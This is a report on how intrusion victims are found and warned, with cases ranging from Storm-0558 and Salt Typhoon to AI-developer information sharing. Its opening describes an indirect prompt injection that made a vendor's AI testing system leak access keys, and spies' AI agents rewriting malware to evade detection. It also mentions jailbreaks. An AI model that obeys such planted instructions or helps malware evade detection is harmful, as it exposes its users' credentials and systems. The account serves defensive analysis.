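Some of the Russian spies' targets appeared only in the spies' plans or early reconnaissance, so an AI developer may be able to warn an organisation before an attack begins. A security company watching the target's computers could not do that. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that connect these spies to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SolarWinds hackers. The spies broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to their own servers, which offered malware for phones and computers. Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. The two companies hold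 very different records, so each could add to what the other knew.

The attack on AI companies began at a single vendor, where the attacker hid instructions in material that the vendor's automated testing system processed. The system then revealed the keys the vendor used to access and pay for several developers' models. The attacker tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. A company that detected one of these attempts might have thought it was the only target, but Anthropic could see that the same attacker was targeting others.

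Stolen access keys make such attackers harder to spot, because their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. Once the developer recognises the misuse, however, it can also identify another victim, because it knows which customer the key belongs to.

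Anthropic says it worked with victims as well as the authorities in the ShinyHunters case. For the 2026 hacking cases in general, it mentions sharing information with "authorities and industry partners where appropriate." If Anthropic tells only the authorities, they must still identify the right person at each victim and pass on the warning.

Each developer sees only what attackers do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. One developer might see them choose a target while another sees them sort the stolen files, and neither would see the whole operation. An attacker who runs a freely available model on private computers leaves no record with any developer.

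### Why a warning can fail

Recipients may not believe a warning, or may lack the staff to act on it. Smith told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that some customers hung up when Microsoft phoned in 2020 to say they were under attack, because they doubted that such a large company would call a small business. Their suspicion was reasonable, since fraudsters often claim to be calling from Microsoft. The company also published 31 blog posts about the attack, but Smith said that many organisations had too few security staff to read and act on them.

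Intruders can also interfere with security software. The Orion backdoor disabled some security products, and malware from the Russian spies in Anthropic's 2026 report blocked security updates on victims' machines. The spies' AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. A computer that suddenly stops sending telemetry may be a useful clue, but only if somebody looks for gaps as well as known traces.

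Hackers may also break into the company observing its customers' systems. Microsoft found the tampered Orion software on its own network in December 2020. It later discovered that the hackers had viewed some of its source code and copied small parts of it, although Smith said there was no evidence that they had reached customer data or used Microsoft's systems to attack others. Intruders who reached a central store of telemetry could learn which victims the analysts had found and how they had detected the intrusions.

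Companies that run AI models for others also hold sensitive records, and they don't always notice when someone steals them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers took customers' prompts from three AI hosting companies for months before researchers caught them. An AI developer's records could include the evidence it uses to identify intrusions at other organisations.

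*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. In the first, criminals stole billing information and access keys. In the second, they entered through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and also took datasets. Fireworks notified the affected customers. One of them, the software company Notion, then published a notice that the breaches had affected some of its own customers. A warning may therefore have to pass through several companies before it reaches everyone whose data the hackers took.

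Observers also have products to sell. Smith argued that customers should move to the cloud because Microsoft had only a limited view of their own servers, and such a move would bring Microsoft more business. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, told the same hearing that the hackers had exploited systemic weaknesses in how Windows checks users' identities. CrowdStrike sells security products that compete with Microsoft's. Both points were reasonable, but each man stressed the part of the problem that his own company could be paid to solve. Anthropic followed its account of the 2025 campaign by arguing that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence. Outsiders cannot check how complete such accounts are, because only the company has the records.

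Commercial interests can also keep a company from disclosing breaches it sees. Smith said that other companies knew of customers the SolarWinds hackers had breached but had not published information about them. Microsoft had concluded that it had no legal obligation to report what it found.

Frontier developers might be harder for an outside observer to protect than most companies. A security company can put its usual sensors on employees' laptops, but computers built specially for training AI models, and the software that manages them, may not run those sensors. The developer can build its own monitoring, but the records then stay in-house. A security company that learned of a new intruder could quickly search thousands of customers' office computers for it, but would have to ask the developer to check the machines that hold the model weights.

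## 2023–2026: Finding all the victims of an attack on a shared cloud service

When an intruder attacks many customers of one cloud service, the provider may be able to list nearly all the victims. Even if the intruder uses a separate server for each victim, every request has to reach the same service and carry something that opens the customer's account, such as a password or a digital token. Investigators may be able to use that password or token to pick out the intruder's requests in the provider's logs.

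Microsoft found those requests unusually easy to recognise in 2023 because the hackers were using a key that should have had no legitimate users. In other attacks, hackers have used passwords and tokens that legitimate users were also using, so investigators had to separate the hackers' activity from normal use.

### Storm-0558 and an old signing key

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the attack in detail. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents for the US government.

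Storm-0558 had obtained one of the keys that Microsoft's login system uses to digitally sign tokens. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, accepts any token with a valid signature, so the hackers could use the key to forge a token for a user without knowing the user's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Exchange Online, it also worked for business and government accounts.

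The US State Department noticed the intrusion first. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when a program read a mailbox in an unusual way. The staff saw other oddities on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts on 16 June. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

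Microsoft first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into devices. Ten days later it discovered the 2016 key had signed their tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 and no longer expected it to sign anything. After Microsoft disabled the key, its own login system was not using it, so investigators could treat any further use as the hackers' work. The investigators also obtained the program the hackers used to sign tokens, which helped narrow the search of Microsoft's logs.

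According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Microsoft had notified a British organisation on 19 June and the US Commerce Department on 23 June, before it understood the role of the key. It probably found these early victims by searching for servers it associated with the group. Evidence from outside Microsoft's logs was also useful. The State Department eventually identified 13 affected accounts of its own, and it found the last of them on a copy of the disk from a server the hackers had rented.

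Microsoft began notifying individual victims around 4 July by text message, email and pop-up, but some mistook the notices for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email asking him to change his password and suspected fraud. He changed it without using the link, and didn't learn that someone had broken into his account until the FBI told him a month later. Microsoft gave the FBI a list of affected accounts on 10 July. By 25 July, less than six weeks after State's first call, the FBI had identified nearly all the American owners. It then arranged for the government to contact every one of them.

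The list of victims may still be incomplete. Microsoft dated the first break-in to 15 May, but the board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. State called Microsoft on 16 June, so a 30-day log would have begun at about the date Microsoft gave. However, the hackers' first known server for this operation also dates from 15 May, which supports Microsoft's date. The key could also have opened other Microsoft and third-party applications, although Microsoft was confident from its logs that the hackers had used it only for email.

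By March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, although its teams had examined 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 the company had announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. Microsoft had found no dump that contained the key, and it took six months to correct the statement.

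Microsoft could therefore trace the use of the key much better than its theft. The key worked only on services that accepted Microsoft's tokens, so the hackers left records whenever they used it. A thief who ran stolen model weights would leave the developer no such records.

### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 criminals whom Mandiant calls UNC5537 logged in to customers' Snowflake accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from computers outside Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. They offered the customers' data for sale and tried to extort money from many of the victims.

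The first sign of the attack was a set of records stolen from an unknown database. Mandiant began investigating them on 19 April, five days after the criminals' earliest known activity at Snowflake, CyberScoop reports. Investigators linked the records to one customer's Snowflake account, and the customer brought in specialists only after someone alerted it, according to Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft*. By 14 May, Mandiant had identified several affected customers. Mandiant and Snowflake notified law enforcement on 22 May, about five weeks after Mandiant began its investigation.

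Here the attackers had a different password for each customer, so investigators had no single key to search for. But many of the logins came from the same places. CyberMaterial's *UNC5537* lists two VPN services, Mullvad and Private Internet Access, which replace a user's internet address with one of their own. It also lists servers rented from a Moldovan company, where the criminals sent stolen data. A login through one of these VPNs might look suspicious at a company whose staff never used it, but elsewhere it might come from an employee who wanted privacy. Snowflake's logs could show such logins for every customer, but each customer would have to work out which ones its own staff had made.

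This may be why the published count is vague. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations received notice of potential exposure. SecurityWeek describes about the same number as affected. The public figures don't show how many of the 165 lost data.

Snowflake's logs also could not show when malware had stolen the passwords. Some of the passwords were several years old, so the companies had probably deleted any records of the original infections. Snowflake had not required customers to use a second login step, such as a code from a phone, and it began planning that requirement only after the attacks.

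Mandiant's investigation also depended on the criminals wanting money. If the attackers had been spies, Mandiant would probably have had no stolen records to trace back to Snowflake.

### Salesloft Drift and the limits of one platform's logs

Drift is an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, which lets one program use an account at another service without a password. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

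*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, dates the thefts of customer data to 8–18 August but does not explain who first noticed them. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which cut off both the attackers and Drift's legitimate connections. Google published its report on 26 August.

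Drift's tokens were genuine, so checking their signatures could not reveal the attackers. Investigators could instead search everything Drift's connection had done in each customer's account for unusual activity. This was easier because the attackers' software identified itself with names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Larsen and colleagues published these names with 20 internet addresses. Of these addresses, 18 belonged to Tor, so they could also have carried other people's traffic.

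The attackers deleted the query jobs they had set up to extract data but did not damage the logs. Customers could therefore ask Salesforce for the exact queries and learn which records the attackers had requested, which Cloud Hopper's victims often could not do.

Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified affected organisations, and Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 that might be affected. Customers such as Cloudflare published their own findings. A platform's records can show which data an attacker copied, but the customer can better judge what the data revealed and whom else to warn.

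Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google announced that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce could not have seen this, because those requests went to Google. Google searched its own records, cancelled the tokens and began notifying the affected accounts' administrators. Larsen and colleagues then advised Drift's customers to treat every token they had stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

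So even a nearly complete list of victims at Salesforce covered only part of the attack. To find the other victims, investigators would have needed the logs of every service that customers had connected to Drift. The attackers also searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and Snowflake. If they used any of these, the evidence would be in the logs of the companies that run those systems.

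### Vercel's second search

Vercel hosts web applications for other companies, which store settings there that may include passwords and access keys. In April 2026 attackers read some settings that customers had not marked as sensitive. They got in through Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel (2026), they used their access at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account, which let them into Vercel's internal systems.

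Vercel first identified and warned a limited group of customers. It searched again with more indicators, and looked more broadly at requests to its network and records of who had read which settings. The second search found a few more victims, as well as customers whose accounts showed signs of compromise apparently unconnected with the attack. The Hacker News (2026) quotes an early statement from Vercel that these other break-ins predated the attack and might have resulted from malware or someone tricking an employee.

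The warning helped the customers with unrelated break-ins, but Vercel would have exaggerated the attack if it had counted them as victims. A provider that searches for suspicious behaviour as well as specific indicators will probably find more unrelated break-ins, and must then work out which intruder was responsible for each one. Outsiders cannot check how well Vercel did this, because it had published no total when it closed the incident on 16 October.

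On 19 April, three days before it announced the results of the wider search, Vercel also published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application, which let any organisation that used Google Workspace check whether its staff had connected the application. Context.ai had hundreds of users across many organisations, and Vercel thought the breach might have affected all of them. The identifier was the same for every victim, whereas the attackers could have used a different control server for each.

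### When the customer notices before the provider

In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue, a company that supplies businesses with information about their competitors, and used its OAuth tokens to copy customers' data from Salesforce. According to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026), the security company ReliaQuest, a Klue customer, noticed the suspicious activity first and alerted Klue. Four other security companies, Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium, also confirmed that attackers had entered their Salesforce accounts.

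Klue says it discovered the attack on 12 June. Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that Klue informed customers directly but did not publish its account until 19 June, after several of them had published theirs. On 16 June, Huntress's staff began receiving emails from someone claiming to have downloaded the company's data. Huntress advised other Klue customers to check their Salesforce logs for Klue's indicators and ask their suppliers for any logs they lacked. It also suggested checking spam folders for the attackers' email.

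The victims could make these checks without knowing who had attacked them, because the tokens linked Klue's customers whoever had stolen them. Huntress suspected a new extortion group called Icarus, which had claimed the attack. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) instead attributes both the Klue and Drift thefts to ShinyHunters. It counts up to 700 victims across a year-long campaign, although Google's figure for Drift alone was more than 700.

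An attack on ConnectWise in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to recognise an intruder who uses a supplier's own credentials. ConnectWise's backup service, formerly called SkyKick, needed broad access to the Microsoft 365 accounts where customers kept their email and documents. According to *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026), the company began investigating suspicious activity on 15 October and confirmed two days later that someone had gained access to the backup application's identities. An intruder with the application's credential could log in as the backup service did, without a code from anyone's phone.

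Microsoft could look up every login with that credential, but many would have come from ordinary backups. Huntress also saw the attackers make themselves administrators in at least one customer's account and try to change the permissions of other applications, including Huntress's security software. ConnectWise warned that disabling its application would not remove access the attackers had gained in other ways. A search for the original credential could show where the attackers had entered, but investigators would need other evidence to trace what they did outside the application.

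Reports of the scale of the attack differ. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) notes that Microsoft said 2,250 customer accounts were targeted, while a circulating headline said they were hacked. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reports that the credential reached nearly 1,000 accounts. Microsoft's logs could in principle support both counts, since they record attempted logins as well as successful ones.

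Some organisations could rule out a breach quickly. According to *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026), Progressive Computing, a managed service provider in New York State, heard about the attack on 16 October. Huntress had alerted it to one customer with a SkyKick product, but it was not the affected product and was already disabled. Within several hours, Progressive Computing had established that neither it nor its customers had been breached.

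### What providers record and what customers can see

State could detect Storm-0558 because it had paid for better logs. Big Yellow Taxi relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes and which Microsoft then supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had that licence. Detection also required knowing what normal access to State's mailboxes looked like, which its staff had spent three years learning. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations examined this log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

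Victims without the licence could not check what Microsoft told them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had entered its mailboxes on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft turned on the detailed logging for Commerce after the attack, but could not provide earlier records because it had never collected them. Britain's NCSC had the same difficulty when it tried to verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity in the UK.

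CISA imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records. Any victim with that log could therefore have searched for the intrusion on its own once it knew what to look for. The board recommended that cloud providers supply logs of all access to customers' business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, or ten years for some valuable records. With such logs, Microsoft might have been able to explain how the hackers obtained the 2016 key.

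A provider can also design its login system to detect forged tokens like the ones Microsoft's system accepted. Google gives tokens unique identifiers wherever it can and records each identifier in a database when it issues the token. A forged token would have no entry there, even if its signature was valid, so Google could reject it. If Google also logged each attempt, it could find every account the forger had tried to open.

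This database would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because Salesforce had issued the tokens that the attackers used. For stolen logins, the board recommended that customers' logs show which tokens came from the same original login, so that an investigator who found one misused token could trace the others.

### What providers are willing to disclose

Even with good logs, a provider may be reluctant to investigate thoroughly or publish the results, because it may find its own mistakes. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the Storm-0558 intrusion and criticised the company for relying on a customer to discover it. Microsoft nevertheless began warning other victims within days and cooperated fully with the board, whereas the hacked managed service providers in Cloud Hopper had often withheld information from their clients.

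Microsoft was slower to share some information. It delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details, and it publicly named Commerce as a victim without warning the department first. There is some reason to wait, because an early theory may be wrong. For example, Microsoft's initial advice led the NCSC to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices, so it spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. The board said providers should share what they know early and be open about what they don't know.

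The law also limited what Microsoft could share. Storm-0558 had broken into some government employees' personal accounts, but Microsoft could not at first tell the agencies which employees were affected. It recommended that the government obtain a warrant, which delayed the agencies' efforts to help their staff.

The board wanted American cloud providers to report suspected state-backed attacks on their systems to the government even when no law required it. It also asked providers and the government to put victims in touch with each other, so that they would not each repeat the same investigation. In June 2023, State had detailed records of how the hackers read its email. Commerce lacked such records and did not learn it was a victim until a week after State called Microsoft.

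## 2024–2026: Salt Typhoon and the telephone carriers

In 2024 American investigators discovered that Chinese state-backed hackers had broken into several of the largest telephone and internet companies in the United States. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. By the end of the year the US government had identified nine American carriers as victims, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen.

In the Storm-0558 case, one company's logs covered all the victims, whereas each telephone carrier ran its own network. Many carriers kept poor records of their network activity. Investigators learned how far the campaign reached largely from servers that the hackers had rented.

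### Inside the routers and wiretap systems

Routers pass traffic from one network to another, so a large carrier's routers handle the communications of millions of people. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the hackers often took over these routers through publicly known flaws, one of which dated from 2018. The agencies had not seen them use a previously unknown flaw. Manufacturers had issued fixes, but many carriers never installed them, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

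Once inside a router, the hackers added their own internet addresses to the list of those allowed to connect, opened extra ports for remote logins, and set up tunnels that carried data out among the normal traffic. They also used routers to collect passwords. When an administrator logs in to a router, the router may send the name and password to a central server for checking. In one case the hackers set a router to record this traffic, then copied the recording to an outside server. The messages were encrypted, but at least one router stored the key in a form that is easy to reverse. The hackers could then have read the passwords and used them on other routers, although in this case somebody stopped them first.

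Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, told reporters in a briefing published by the White House (2024) that the hackers had taken over one administrator's account at one carrier, which had access to more than 100,000 routers. Neuberger believed such broad access let the hackers locate millions of people and record calls at will. They located a large number of phones around Washington, apparently to work out which ones belonged to government officials, and then collected the calls and texts of probably fewer than 100 people.

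The hackers also entered the systems that carriers use for wiretaps. A 1994 law requires carriers to build their networks so that the authorities can carry out court-ordered surveillance. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* quotes an FBI official who said that the hackers had explored other parts of two victims' networks before moving to the wiretap systems. Some of the court orders concern suspected foreign agents, so China could have learned from the records which of its spies the United States was watching.

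### Why the carriers did not notice

Much of this activity looked like routine administration, because network engineers also record traffic, build tunnels and edit lists of permitted addresses. Some of the hackers' changes made a router log their commands as coming from a local address. They also deleted logs, stopped routers from sending copies to central storage, and sometimes restored the original settings afterwards. On some Cisco devices they worked inside a container, a separate compartment for running programs, which administrators seldom monitor closely.

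Many carriers would have had little to examine even if the hackers had deleted nothing. Nextgov/FCW reported that many of the breached systems lacked proper logging. Cybersecurity Dive explains that carriers had also assembled their networks over decades of mergers, and few could see all the equipment they owned. As with BRICKSTORM, the hackers worked on devices that do not run the usual security software, so a security company's telemetry from office computers would have revealed little.

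In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned of weaknesses in the carriers' networks, but CISA withheld it for four years (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Senator Ron Wyden said that if CISA had published it at once, Congress would have had time to impose security standards and prevent the attack. It is hard to judge whether he is right. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old system that carriers use to exchange information about calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. Standards that also required carriers to fix known flaws in their routers would probably have helped more.

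### From federal networks to the hackers' servers

CISA's threat hunters, who search networks for intruders that have set off no alarm, had already seen the group in federal systems without recognizing it. Jen Easterly, CISA's director, said in January 2025 that they had treated it as a separate campaign under another name, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. Cybersecurity Dive adds that they connected evidence from two civilian bodies.

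Easterly wrote in CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* that the federal evidence, together with tips from industry, enabled law enforcement to obtain images (complete copies) of private servers the hackers had rented. CyberScoop reports that obtaining the images required court orders. According to Easterly, the images showed how widely the campaign had spread, and the government used them to notify known and suspected victims and offer them technical help.

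McAfee had found the victims of Shady RAT in much the same way, by reading the logs on a control server. The method suited the Salt Typhoon case because it didn't depend on the victims' own records. Easterly did not describe the contents of the images, but such a server may hold stolen files, hacking tools and the addresses of machines it has contacted. One image can reveal many victims only if the hackers used the same server against all of them. The SolarWinds hackers set up a separate server for nearly every machine, so an image of one of their servers would have revealed far less.

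Easterly, who was due to leave office the following week, presented the case as evidence of better cooperation between agencies and companies. Her account is plausible, but she declined to say when or how CISA had first seen the hackers, so outsiders cannot tell how long the evidence from federal networks existed before anyone connected it with the carriers. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this evidence did not prevent the attacks on the carriers.

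The different name may have delayed the connection. The 2025 advisory lists five names that security companies use for overlapping activity, including GhostEmperor and RedMike, and warns that they may not refer to exactly the same hackers. An analyst who searches for one name could easily miss evidence filed under another.

### What T-Mobile saw on a connected network

T-Mobile found signs of a breach at another carrier when hackers tried to reach T-Mobile's systems through that carrier's network. Simon (2024), T-Mobile's chief security officer, wrote in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* that the attempts came from the network of a wireline provider, which carries calls and data over cables. T-Mobile staff had noticed unauthorised users running commands on the company's network devices, according to Axios' *T-Mobile says it stopped hackers from breaching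 systems* (2024). T-Mobile cut the connection because it believed that hackers had compromised the other network and might still be there. It shared its findings with the government and the industry, but could not say whether the intruder was Salt Typhoon or a similar group.

PhoneArena (2026) retells a fuller account that Simon gave to Bloomberg. After hearing about the Salt Typhoon attacks, T-Mobile's staff became suspicious of a router in a California data centre that seemed to be communicating with another T-Mobile device near the company's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. When they checked the router, it was switched off. They traced the traffic to another provider's router in Chicago, which someone had disguised as the California one so that it could connect more easily to the Washington device. Simon and colleagues drove to that device and cut its cable with scissors.

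T-Mobile says the hackers entered some equipment at the edge of its network but did not reach customer data. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that T-Mobile's report on the attack contains too little technical detail for outsiders to verify this.

News of the attacks on other carriers had alerted T-Mobile's staff, which helped them even without an indicator from another victim. A list of known control servers would probably not have exposed the intruder, because the traffic came from a provider that T-Mobile trusted. According to the 2025 advisory, the hackers used such links between carriers both to enter networks and to take data out. The carrier at one end of a link may see something that the carrier at the other end has missed. T-Mobile could tell the provider which router to examine, but the public accounts do not name the provider or show whether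 it already knew about the breach.

### The guide that revealed a ninth carrier

The government also told carriers how the hackers operated. On 22 November 2024, officials shared intelligence with telecommunications executives at a meeting described in the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Executives* (2024). They sent major carriers a hunting guide to the hackers' techniques and asked them to search for those techniques and call for help if they found anything. Neuberger announced on 27 December that the guide had led to the discovery of a ninth American victim.

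This is one of the clearest known cases in which shared tradecraft exposed a breach. Neuberger did not say what the ninth carrier had found, but the 2025 advisory contains clues that could help a carrier search for the hackers. They often numbered their list of permitted addresses 20, or 50 or 10 if 20 was taken. They named one recording of traffic "mycap", and the port numbers they chose for remote logins often followed a pattern. A carrier can look for these habits even if the hackers attacked it from different addresses than they used against other victims.

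The advisory also tells carriers to compare each router's current settings with the last approved version. This comparison could reveal an intruder even at a carrier that has kept no old logs, but not an intruder who had already restored the settings and left.

Finding only one new victim does not show that the remaining carriers were clean. Neuberger did not say how many had searched, or how many had records good enough for the search to succeed.

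### From nine carriers to 80 countries

The known scale of the campaign grew quickly. In December 2024 Nextgov/FCW reported that it had affected about 80 telecommunications providers in the United States and abroad. By August 2025 the FBI had found that the group had targeted hotels, transport companies, military networks and other organisations in about 80 countries. The Daily Herald reported at least 200 American victims. The FBI had notified at least 600 organisations that the hackers had shown interest in their systems, but that figure includes an unknown number that the hackers never breached. In February 2026 Norway confirmed that the group had also broken into organisations there.

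The FBI gave the August figures when agencies from 13 countries published the joint advisory. According to CISA, the advisory drew on investigations up to July 2025. Anyone could read it and download its indicators in a form that security software can use. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security specialist, praised it in Defense One as a useful guide for companies that had been struggling to remove the hackers for a year or more. Those companies might reasonably have wanted it sooner, since the American investigation had begun in late spring or early summer 2024.

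The agencies had some reason to warn victims privately first. According to the advisory, when one company starts removing the hackers, they may hide more carefully in other networks. The hackers also broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to check whether anyone had detected them. Publishing the indicators would have alerted them in every network at once. But the delay in publishing also left organisations that were not on any agency's list without the instructions that the warned victims received.

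### Mismatched lists and companies that did not look

The agencies disagreed about which companies were victims. Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* reports that the FBI and CISA had different lists. The National Security Agency thought the hackers had probably affected Comcast, while CISA believed they might have compromised Digital Realty, which runs more than 300 data centres. The agencies may have had different evidence or different standards for counting a victim.

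An anonymous source told Defense One that outside lawyers at two major American carriers had instructed incident response staff not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. The source did not name the carriers. If the report is true, neither a government warning nor a hunting guide could have exposed a breach at those companies unless someone overruled the lawyers. A company that finds no breach has nothing to disclose, which gives its lawyers a motive to discourage a search.

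Senator Maria Cantwell complained in early 2026 that AT&T and Verizon were blocking the release of security assessments that Mandiant, an outside firm, had made after the attack. Releasing them might help intruders by revealing weaknesses that the carriers had not yet fixed, but without them Congress had to rely on the companies' own assurances.

An official inquiry might have answered some of these questions. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had examined the attack on Microsoft's email service the year before, was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* (2025) found no sign by July that the administration had replaced them. The Federal Communications Commission had announced its own investigation, but Just Security did not expect a public report. The board could have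 asked when CISA first saw the group, why its evidence did not lead investigators to the carriers sooner, and how many carriers had searched their networks.

### How much sharing achieved

The hackers had been active long before any of this sharing began. The campaign started by 2019 according to the FBI and by 2021 according to the joint advisory, while officials said in December 2024 that it had been under way for up to two years. Even on the shortest estimate, the hackers could have been spying for about a year and a half before the American investigation started. Evidence from federal networks and industry then led to warnings for hundreds of organisations in little more than a year. Sharing therefore helped mostly by uncovering more victims rather than catching the first breaches early.

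Even after the hackers had been discovered, officials said in December 2024 that they were still inside American networks. An FBI official quoted in Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* said that the companies that had worked with the government longest had made the most progress in removing them. Washington Technology's *Telecom firms form new cyber information-sharing group* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, there was still no clear public sign that carriers had fully removed them.

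That month eight companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Comcast, formed a new ISAC. The industry already had a government ISAC, which dates from 1984 and is now run by CISA. Mark Clancy, by then T-Mobile's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government's involvement had made some companies hesitate to share sensitive information. They had also held back reports of activity that seemed minor but turned out to be part of something bigger. The new group excludes government agencies from its discussions so that members can share preliminary findings.

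Clancy used SIM boxes as an example of what carriers can learn from each other. Criminals send spam through these devices, which hold many SIM cards. T-Mobile may find a box on its own network while the server controlling it is on another carrier's, so someone has to look at both networks. The same is true when a hacked router on one network attacks a neighbouring one.

A group of companies cannot do what the government did to help discover Salt Typhoon, because it cannot see into federal networks or seek a court order for a copy of a hacker's server. The members plan to pass useful findings to federal agencies and will stay in the older ISAC. Clancy also said that the new group would not be fully effective until it grew beyond its eight founding members.

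## 2023–2026: What frontier AI developers have agreed to share

In March 2025, frontier AI developers agreed to share security information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The agreement lets members share evidence of a break-in, but its published terms don't require them to. The Forum has not published a case in which evidence from one member exposed an intruder at another.

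The founders gave the Forum a mandate to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. But its executive director, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that it has a policy against lobbying.

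The members took another 20 months to sign an agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year of that time working with the companies' specialists and lawyers to define what the agreement would cover and to arrange legal protections. It also tried some smaller exchanges. It helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and about reports OpenAI had published on people who misused its models.

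### Who takes part

In June 2026 the Forum had six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. All six had signed the agreement, Meserole told the subcommittee.

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this in May. Neither its May brief nor Meserole's testimony in June named an outside company that had joined, so the exchange had probably not yet grown beyond the six companies.

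xAI, which makes the Grok models, is outside the Forum. In a 2025 assessment of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with others in the industry. If the same spies broke into OpenAI and xAI, OpenAI's evidence could reach Anthropic through the Forum, but it would reach xAI only if OpenAI or someone else passed it on separately. Chinese developers are also outside the Forum. The institute noted that Chinese rules require them to report certain incidents to the authorities, but these rules mostly concern unlawful content.

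### What the agreement covers

Members may share information in three categories. The examples below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The last column covers whether evidence of a break-in would fit each category.

| Category | Examples | Evidence of a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to fool a model, tampering with training data | Perhaps, if the intruder exploited a flaw that endangers the model |
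| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, cyber-threat indicators | Yes |
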